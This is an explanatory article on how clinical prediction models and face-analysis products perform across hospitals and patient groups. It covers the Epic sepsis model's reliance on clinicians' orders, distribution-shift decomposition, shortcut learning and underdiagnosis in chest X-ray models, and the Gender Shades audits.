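The definition of sepsis better explains the gap. According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan account of the study, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but measured how well the model predicted the cases clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. Another hospital group that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes found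 an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

### Before and after the doctor suspects sepsis

If a model's score rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, it only indicates what the doctor already suspects. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from such late scores in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They calculated the results for 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. The strictest version kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician suspects sepsis.

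| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital can therefore look excellent or useless, depending on which of its risk scores the auditor counts. Only the result in the last row shows whether the model warns doctors of something new. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

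Some of the fall comes from having less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Their method may also have contributed, because it represents each stay by its highest score, and a stay cut off after a few hours has fewer chances of a high score than one lasting several days. But the Epic model's AUC fell further than the comparison model's, which suggests that the Epic model relied partly on doctors' suspicions.

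A model like this may also fail at another hospital. If 75% of the patients for whom doctors order a certain test are ill, the model may learn to predict a 75% risk whenever that test is ordered. At a hospital where doctors order the test more freely and only 55% of those patients are ill, it will still predict 75%. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) analyzes such a case mathematically. Where clinicians' actions were a less reliable signal, the model's predictions were worse than assigning every patient a 50% risk.

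### Differences between hospitals

Lyons and colleagues compared the original model's performance at nine hospitals in 2023. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. One likely reason is that very ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it.

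*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined these hospitals with two other studies, for a total of 922,754 patients or stays. The pooled AUC was 0.65. According to the heterogeneity index, 99.7% of the variation between sites came from real differences rather than chance. Chance variation is tiny in samples this large, so even modest differences between hospitals would produce a high index. The index does rule out sampling chance as the explanation for Michigan's poor result.

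### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a large set of decision trees and addresses the complaint about missing tuning by letting each hospital adjust the model with its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The original model, running in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, and easier patients can't explain the improvement because both versions ran on the same visits. All four sites had tuned the new version, so the study can't separate the benefit of tuning from that of the new design.

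The sites needed very different alert thresholds to catch 60% of cases. Michigan needed a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

The number of false alarms also varied. Per 1,000 visits, the model caught 25 of 41 sepsis cases at Michigan with about 190 alerts, and 11 of 18 at MetroHealth with about 50 alerts. Michigan's alert rate was close to the original model's in 2021, although the two studies covered different patients and defined sepsis differently.

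These figures leave out between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. If the excluded cases counted as missed, the share caught would fall from 60% to between 42% and 54%.

When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The new model seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did. However, doctors saw its alerts during the study, and an alert might have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts themselves could have caused some predictions to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues thought this probably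 had little effect, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model came into use.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with a silent test, reported in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran a locally trained copy of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing anyone the scores. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 under the same definition of sepsis, within the range from the four live sites. With the same patients and scores, two other standard definitions gave AUCs of 0.85 and 0.94. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC under the first definition fell to 0.75, a larger drop than Wong and colleagues had found.

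The mix of patients also affects the AUC. About two thirds of the Mass General Brigham visits were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily rank most of those patients below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The 2021 study tested only hospital stays, so part of the apparent rise from 0.63 to 0.89 comes from adding patients who are easier to rank. The side-by-side comparison of the two versions is better evidence that the model improved.

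Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The model's performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no notable differences beyond that. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, who had sepsis more often. These results are reassuring about how well the model ranks patients within each group, but they don't show whether a shared threshold misses more cases in one group than in another.

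By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Why performance fell

A score may do worse at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to judge, or because the same measurements go with different outcomes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to measure how much each of these contributes. Suppose that a model built at hospital A moves to hospital B, with these results:

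| Patients | Share at A | Share at B | Error rate at A | Error rate at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One illness | 60% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Several illnesses | 40% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Organ transplant | 0% | 30% | unknown | 30% |

The average error is 9% at A and 20% at B. An auditor can't simply apply A's error rates to B's patients, because A had no transplant patients. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the hospitals on a *shared* mix, which gives most weight to kinds of patient common at both. If p is a group's share at A and q its share at B, its weight is proportional to

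p × q / (p + q).

For patients with one illness this is 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2. For those with several it is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8, also 0.2, and for transplant patients it is zero. The shared mix is therefore half one-illness patients and half patients with several. On this mix, A's error rates average 10% and B's average 15%, so the rise splits into three parts:

20 − 9 = (10 − 9) + (15 − 10) + (20 − 15)

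One point comes from a shift towards kinds of patient that were common in the training data but are harder to predict. Five points come from a change in how the data relate to the outcome, so the model makes more errors at B on the same kinds of patient. The last five come from patients who were rare or absent in the training data.

Real records contain dozens of measurements and don't divide neatly into three groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which hospital a patient came from. If trained on equal numbers of patients from each hospital, it should give a patient with one illness a one-in-three chance of coming from B, and a patient with several illnesses an even chance. Weighting each patient from A by their predicted chance of coming from B, and each patient from B by their predicted chance of coming from A, produces the shared mix without anyone defining groups.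 This works only if the hospitals' data overlap. Image models can often identify the hospital from the image itself, in which case almost no patients would count as shared.

Each part needs a different remedy, as the researchers showed with models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. When the training data had too many young people, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data had nobody over 25, the researchers had to add new examples of older people, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

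To test the method on a changed link between the data and employment, researchers trained a model in West Virginia without education data. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the drop to the changed link. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any new training data from Maryland.

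A missing measurement, a new habit among doctors or a different definition of the illness can look exactly like a changed relationship. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary sepsis model that fails at a second hospital and doesn't improve much after attempts to fix it. The arithmetic shows where the loss occurs, but someone who knows both hospitals still has to find its cause.

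Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, applied a related method to 10,693 patients at five Dutch heart hospitals. They built models to predict death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure, training each on four hospitals and testing it on the fifth. Four of the five models did worse at the outside hospital. After the researchers reweighted the outside patients to resemble the training patients, the gap shrank or disappeared for three hospitals, which suggests that those models still work for the kind of patient they were trained on. The gap remained for the fourth hospital.

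They also measured how far each patient was from the training data, using an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress records and then reconstruct them. Its reconstruction error is larger for unfamiliar records. A developer can share the trained network with other hospitals without sharing any patient's record. At all five hospitals, predictions were clearly worse for the unfamiliar patients.

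However, only about 3% of the patients died, or about 45 at the smallest hospital, and comparisons between small groups rely on even fewer deaths. The researchers also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a worse Brier score on patients whose risk is 20% than on patients whose risk is 2%. If unfamiliar patients were also at greater risk, some of the gap would appear however well calibrated the model was.

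### When outcomes arrive late or never

These methods require data on what happened to patients at the new hospital. A hospital that predicts death within 30 days has to wait a month to check each prediction. In the meantime, it can estimate the model's performance by reweighting old results to match the current mix of patients. This assumes that the error rate for each kind of patient hasn't changed.

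The estimate can be badly wrong if the data system has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. The researchers simulated two changes that look alike in the data. In one, more customers really were less active, and in the other, a faulty database link recorded zero activity for half of all customers. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of cases caught.

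| Method of estimating the F1 score | Average error, customers less active | Average error, faulty link |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing changed | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Reweight old results | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Assume that only the recording changed | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Reweighting gave nearly perfect estimates after the real change, but after the fault its estimates were worse than those made with no correction. In a hospital, a similar fault would be a broken laboratory feed that made sick patients' results look normal. Leest and colleagues propose tracking each step that produces the data, so that engineers know which step failed. The engineers can then reproduce the fault in old records with known outcomes and combine that with reweighting. Separating the two causes generally improved the estimates, though the faults in these tests were simulated.

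If a model predicts abnormal blood results, a hospital can check its predictions only for patients whose doctors ordered the test, and doctors order tests mostly for patients they are worried about. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimated how a model from one hospital would perform at three others when results were missing in this way. Correcting only for differences between the hospitals' patients, or only for the missing results, could give a misleading estimate, so an auditor has to correct for both together.

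A hospital can also monitor a model's predictions. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) traces a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the size of particular groups, without using outcomes. In an old set of breast cancer records, the predicted rate of malignancy was 25 percentage points lower after January 1989 than during that month. Almost all of the fall came from a larger share of cases in which one feature of the cell nuclei looked normal. The method explains why the predictions changed, but it can't establish whether they were right.

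### Predicting the wrong outcome

Even a complete and prompt record of outcomes doesn't help if it records the wrong thing. US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such score at a large teaching hospital. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and it was well calibrated on cost for both Black and White patients, so it would have passed an audit that compared predicted with actual costs.

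But the hospital used the score to find the patients who most needed help, and for that purpose it was biased. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. If two people have the same five illnesses but one receives $10,000 of care and the other $8,000, a model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second person as less in need.

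Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have fixed the bias, because their records would have shown the same low spending. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which let them measure illness separately from cost. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients, which raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 18% to 47%. They then worked with the developer to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced Black patients' excess of chronic illnesses at any given score by 84%.

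## Chest X-ray models across hospitals and patient groups

A model that is equally accurate for men and women at one hospital may not be at another. Researchers have studied this mostly with chest X-rays because several hospitals have released large collections that include patients' age and sex. Two of the collections also record race. With these collections, a team can train a model on X-rays from one hospital and compare its errors for each patient group at several others.

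### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to spot signs of pneumonia. They used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, and kept a third set, from Indiana, for testing. The AUCs were:

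| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| NIH | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The Mount Sinai and NIH models each did worse at the other hospital than at their own. The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.81 on one and 0.73 on the other, so it's hard to see how it could score 0.93 on the two together.

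Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. If the two sets are pooled and every X-ray with pneumonia is paired with every X-ray without it, then in about three quarters of the pairs the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A program could rank all of those pairs correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai image high and every NIH image low, without using anything in the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that such a program would have an AUC of 0.86.

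A network that the researchers trained to tell the two hospitals' images apart correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but it didn't need the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

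The hospital is a shortcut, like the grass behind the cows. It correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. To test for such *shortcut learning*, Zech and colleagues built datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model's AUC was 0.74 on the pooled data and 0.73 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.90 on the pooled data and 0.64 in Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the fall there from 0.73 to 0.64 could be chance, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.64 is too large to be.

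Collecting data from more hospitals may still help. In the first experiment, the model trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the margin of error was wide. But a pooled test set can make such a model look much better than it is.

Shortcuts also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart perfectly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the scanner's manufacturer helped predict the diagnosis. Other shortcuts work across hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and a model may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. The model could pass external validation at any hospital where most patients in the test set had already been treated,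 but miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The original Epic sepsis model had a similar weakness, since its scores partly reflected what doctors had already done.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity in external tests, so they raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%.

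### Which patients the models miss

Models can also use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined whether models miss illness more often in some groups than in others. They trained networks on three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and the NIH images. They also trained one on all three combined (707,626 X-rays).

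The study focused on the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. The *underdiagnosis rate* is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as "no finding". If a hospital used the model to decide whom a doctor sees first, these patients would go to the back of the queue. The researchers consider underdiagnosis worse than confusing one disease with another, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who can correct it.

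Only the Boston data included race and insurance. In that data, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women than for men, and higher for patients under 20 than for older ones. They were also higher for Black and Hispanic patients, and for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were usually higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. The model missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in White women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were female, Black or on Medicaid, but the smallest combined groups did not always have the highest rates.

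At Stanford, too, the model missed more illness in women and younger patients. In the NIH data, it did worst on men and on people over 80. That test set included few people over 80. The NIH also admits patients because they have an illness under study there, so its patients differ from those at an ordinary hospital.

The groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was biased toward classifying these patients as healthy, because lower accuracy alone would have produced more errors of both kinds. The pattern tended to reverse when they measured how many of the patients classified as healthy were actually ill. That share was smaller among young patients than old ones, because illness was less common among the young.

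### How disease rates create a gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that one can't tell from these results whether the model or the data caused the gaps. The groups differed in age and in how common each disease was, and such differences can produce unequal error rates when the same threshold is used for everyone. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race. Among women under 40, 14% to 15% of Asian and White women and 21% of Black women had no finding.

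Suppose that 80% of a clinic's healthy patients have a clear X-ray and 20% have a faint shadow. Among its ill patients, 40% have a faint shadow and 60% have an obvious sign of disease. These percentages are the same at every age, but 800 of the clinic's 1,000 older patients are ill, compared with 300 of its 1,000 younger ones.

| X-ray | Older, ill | Older, healthy | Younger, ill | Younger, healthy |
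|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 160 | 0 | 560 |
| Faint shadow | 320 | 40 | 120 | 140 |
| Obvious sign | 480 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 300 | 700 |

In this example, an older patient with a faint shadow has an 11% chance of being healthy (40 of 360), and a younger one has a 54% chance (140 of 260). A perfectly calibrated model that can recognise age from the image and classifies anyone with at least a 50% chance of being healthy as "no finding" would miss 120 of the 300 younger ill patients (40%) and none of the older ones. It would also raise false alarms for 20% of healthy older patients and no younger ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported this pattern, which arises here even though every label is correct.

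The gap depends on the model being able to recognise a patient's age. If it couldn't, it would give every patient with a faint shadow the same 29% chance of being healthy (180 of 620) and classify them all as ill.

A gap in missed diagnoses between age groups can look like a gap between races. For example, a model might miss 40% of a clinic's young ill patients and none of its older ones. If 60% of the clinic's ill Black patients are young but only 30% of its ill White patients are, the model will miss 24% of the ill Black patients and 12% of the ill White patients, even though race plays no part in its predictions.

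Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where disease rates differ, because a missed patient suffers the same harm whatever the statistical reason. In the invented clinic, raising the threshold to 60% would catch all 120 missed patients but cause 140 more false alarms. The researchers were wary of giving each group its own threshold, because small groups have too few patients to set one reliably and the number of thresholds multiplies with every added trait.

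Knowing the cause still matters for choosing a remedy. A new threshold or reweighted training data can correct for different disease rates but not for wrong labels. Suppose doctors recorded 20 of 100 ill patients in some group as healthy. A model that learned to repeat their mistakes would match the labels and pass an audit, while one that correctly detected all 100 would appear to have raised 20 false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test sets, so any such mistakes were in both. Bernhardt and colleagues see relabelling the images as the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

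Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports. When checked against radiologists, the Stanford software had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding".

### Balancing the test set

The same Imperial College London group then measured how much of the gap came from the make-up of the test data. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on the Boston and Stanford data. They set each threshold so that the model classified 20% of all ill patients as "no finding". Then they redrew the test sets, using some images more than once, so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. They did the same for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

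| Error | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill but classified "no finding", Boston | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Balanced | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Ill but classified "no finding", Stanford | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Balanced | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Missed effusion, Boston | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| | Balanced | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Missed effusion, Stanford | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
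| | Balanced | 22% | 20% | 28% |

Balancing removed most of the racial gap for "no finding" but hardly changed the gap for effusion. In Boston, Black patients without an effusion also had fewer false alarms than White patients (16% against 22%), and their AUC was no lower, so a different threshold would narrow the gap. At Stanford, the model was somewhat worse at telling which Black patients had an effusion, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Its AUC after balancing was 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian patients.

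Black patients in both collections were younger on average, so balancing the test set to give every racial group the same age distribution shows how much of the gap is due to age. But if the hospital used the model, its Black patients would still be younger and the model would still miss more of their illnesses. Balancing also adds no new patients. In Boston, the confidence interval for Asian patients' underdiagnosis rate shrank from 15–19% to 18–19%, although the test set still had only 562 Asian patients to draw on, so the narrower interval overstates the precision of the estimate.

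Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's patients. The Stanford model had the same underdiagnosis rates in Boston as the Boston model, 25% for Black and 19% for White patients, which suggests that the test set was responsible. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two models could have learned the same bias from similar training data.

### Race and age inside the network

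A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and its last layer converts those numbers into a diagnosis. To test whether the numbers contain information about race, researchers can freeze the rest of the network and train a new last layer to predict race instead of disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did this for race, age and sex in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using models trained to detect disease in the Boston X-rays. The new layers predicted all three traits much better than chance.

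This doesn't prove that the models used race to diagnose disease. Glocker and colleagues had run the same test on a network trained only on everyday photographs. Its features predicted the race of Stanford patients with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, about the same as the disease model's 0.78 to 0.80. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. X-rays contain information about race, and almost any way of processing them preserves some of it.

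Shortcut testing, from *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), examines many versions of a model to check whether those that encode a trait more strongly also have larger gaps in error rates. Yang and colleagues found that they do. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. For collapsed lungs, it was 0.59 for sex. These correlations are strong, but something else that varied between the versions could have affected both the encoding and the gaps.

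### Making error rates equal

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so large groups count for more than small ones. Yang and colleagues compared it with five alternatives:

- *Resampling* makes the network train on the groups in more equal numbers.
- *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error of the worst-off group instead of the average. At each step it gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors.
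- *Adversarial training*, which they tried in two versions, adds a second network that tries to guess a patient's group from the first network's internal numbers. Training then changes the first network so that the guesses fail.
- *Weight averaging* takes an average of the network's settings over the course of training and ignores groups altogether.

They trained 3,456 models on the Boston data to cover every combination of method, settings, trait and finding (effusion, collapsed lung, enlarged heart or "no finding").

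Ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. For enlarged hearts, the share of missed cases differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close that gap while keeping the AUC about the same. Balancing the test set by age, race and disease rate, much as Glocker and colleagues had done, reduced some of the gaps, but significant ones remained.

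Among the "no finding" models, those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. A doctor using a model with more equal error rates would need to know that a predicted risk of 30% might correspond to different actual risks for a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old.

### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on five outside collections, one from Stanford, two from Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, much as Miller and colleagues had found for accuracy. Fairness was far less predictable. The correlation between the size of the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was at least 0.5 for eight of the 16 combinations of finding and trait, reaching 0.98 for effusion and age. It was positive but weaker for three and negative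 for the other five, where models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

A simple identity shows how a fair model can become unfair:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error

When a model moves to a new hospital, the gap between two groups stays the same only if their error rates change by the same amount. For example, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost identical underdiagnosis rates for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Nobody could have predicted this gap from an audit at Stanford, because nearly all of it came from the move.

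Developers often have to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it, so Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using Boston data alone. They discarded models with a poor overall AUC. Then, for 42 combinations of outside collection, finding and trait, they measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than that of the fairest model available. Picking the model whose internal numbers contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, one of the adversarial versions did best, which fits this result because it is designed to remove that information.

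A likely reason is that the link between age and illness differs from place to place. A model that uses this link may happen to have equal error rates across age groups in Boston but unequal ones in Hanoi. This is less likely with a model that doesn't use the link.

The rule is a better starting point than the gap measured at the home hospital, but it doesn't replace local testing. It does better on average across many settings, not necessarily in each one. Stanford's was the only outside dataset that recorded race, so the evidence about race comes only from moving models from one US hospital to another. The researchers also chose a new threshold for each dataset, which a hospital can do only once it has correct diagnoses for some of its own patients. Hiding a trait from the model can also do harm where the trait is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

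### Models trained on images and reports

Newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without a list of diagnoses for each image. To check for pneumonia, a user supplies two sentences, one saying the patient has pneumonia and one saying the patient does not, and the model calculates which is closer to the image. In theory, such models should learn fewer labelling errors, although a report can still contain a radiologist's mistake.

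Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared CheXzero, a vision-language foundation model, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. The model's overall accuracy was comparable to theirs or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on the three conditions the paper highlights. But the share of cases it missed differed more by sex, age and race than the share the radiologists missed, especially between White men and Black women.

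This comparison matters because a model might assist or replace radiologists, who also miss more illness in some groups. A model with a gap could still be an improvement if the radiologists' gap were larger, but here it was smaller. The sample provides weak evidence on race. If the 666 images resemble the whole Stanford collection, only about 36 come from Black patients, and only those with a given condition count towards the share of missed cases.

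The researchers found gaps on larger collections too. On images from Boston, CheXzero's underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. On 39,053 images from Spain, they examined 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest age gap was 100 points, for breathing tubes in the windpipe. However, only 163 images showed one, and doctors already know about a tube they inserted, so failing to detect it is hardly a missed diagnosis.

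On 480 Boston X-rays, a new last layer using CheXzero's internal numbers also recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three other radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race. The comparison is uneven because the layer had learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) had reported that another large model's internal numbers separated patients by sex and race more clearly than those of a network trained only on Stanford data. Glocker and colleagues' photograph network also reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients at Stanford, so CheXzero's result is weak evidence that it relies on race.

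Yang and colleagues added the patient's group to the sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for "no finding" and for cloudy areas in the lung, but not for pneumonia.

The study also compared CheXzero with a conventional network trained on labelled images, which had almost the same AUC for "no finding" in Boston (0.84 against 0.85). On Boston test images that neither model had trained on, CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups for every trait and finding compared. On images from Stanford, the NIH, Spain and Vietnam, the conventional network generally had the smaller gaps. A hospital in Spain that chose between the models using the Boston results would probably have picked the less fair one for its own patients.

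## Face analysis tests: Gender Shades and the US government's programme

The chest X-ray studies relied on collections that hospitals had already released, but researchers who wanted to audit face software found too few people from some groups in the existing test sets. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two of these sets, IJB-A and Adience. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. IJB-A was also three quarters male. Only 4.4% of the people in it were women with darker skin, so a program could have been wrong about all of them and still scored above 95%.

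### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliaments publish such portraits, and these six had a high share of women. Of the people in the set, 45% were women and 46% had darker skin.

Gender Shades labelled skin type instead of race, because countries define races differently and skin colour varies widely within each race. The researchers used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, from skin that always burns in the sun to skin that almost never does. A dermatologist assigned the final labels, and the researchers grouped types one to three as lighter and four to six as darker. They judged each person's sex from name, title and appearance. Lighting changes how skin looks in a photograph, so some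 labels are probably wrong, but a one-step error affects the results only if it confuses types three and four.

They then ran the portraits through three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. Microsoft and IBM made two of them, and the Chinese company Megvii made the third, Face++. The error rates were:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
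| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on their figures is only 5 or 6 points. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, in case the European portraits were better photographs than the African ones, which would have made lighter-skinned people easier to classify. The products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

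Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. An auditor who tested sex and skin separately would have found error rates of only 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, because each figure averages darker-skinned women with a group for which the product worked much better. Separate tests can even miss a problem completely. Suppose that the four groups are equal in size, and that a program misclassifies 20% of darker-skinned women, 20% of lighter-skinned men and no one else. Its error rate is then 10% for women, men, darker-skinned people and lighter-skinned people. Testing combinations of traits, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, is called *intersectional* testing.

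### The second audit

Raji and Buolamwini tested the three products again in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

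The three companies named in the first audit did much better than Amazon, and two of them did much better than Kairos. This suggests that public criticism led them to improve their products, but nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's product on these portraits before, so those products may have been improving too.

It's also unclear how far the gains extended to other photographs and tasks. The second audit used the same portraits and the same task as the first, and the companies knew about both. They may have collected more varied training data, which would probably help with other tasks, or they may have adjusted only the part of the product that guesses sex. To find out, an auditor would need new photographs and a different task, such as estimating age.

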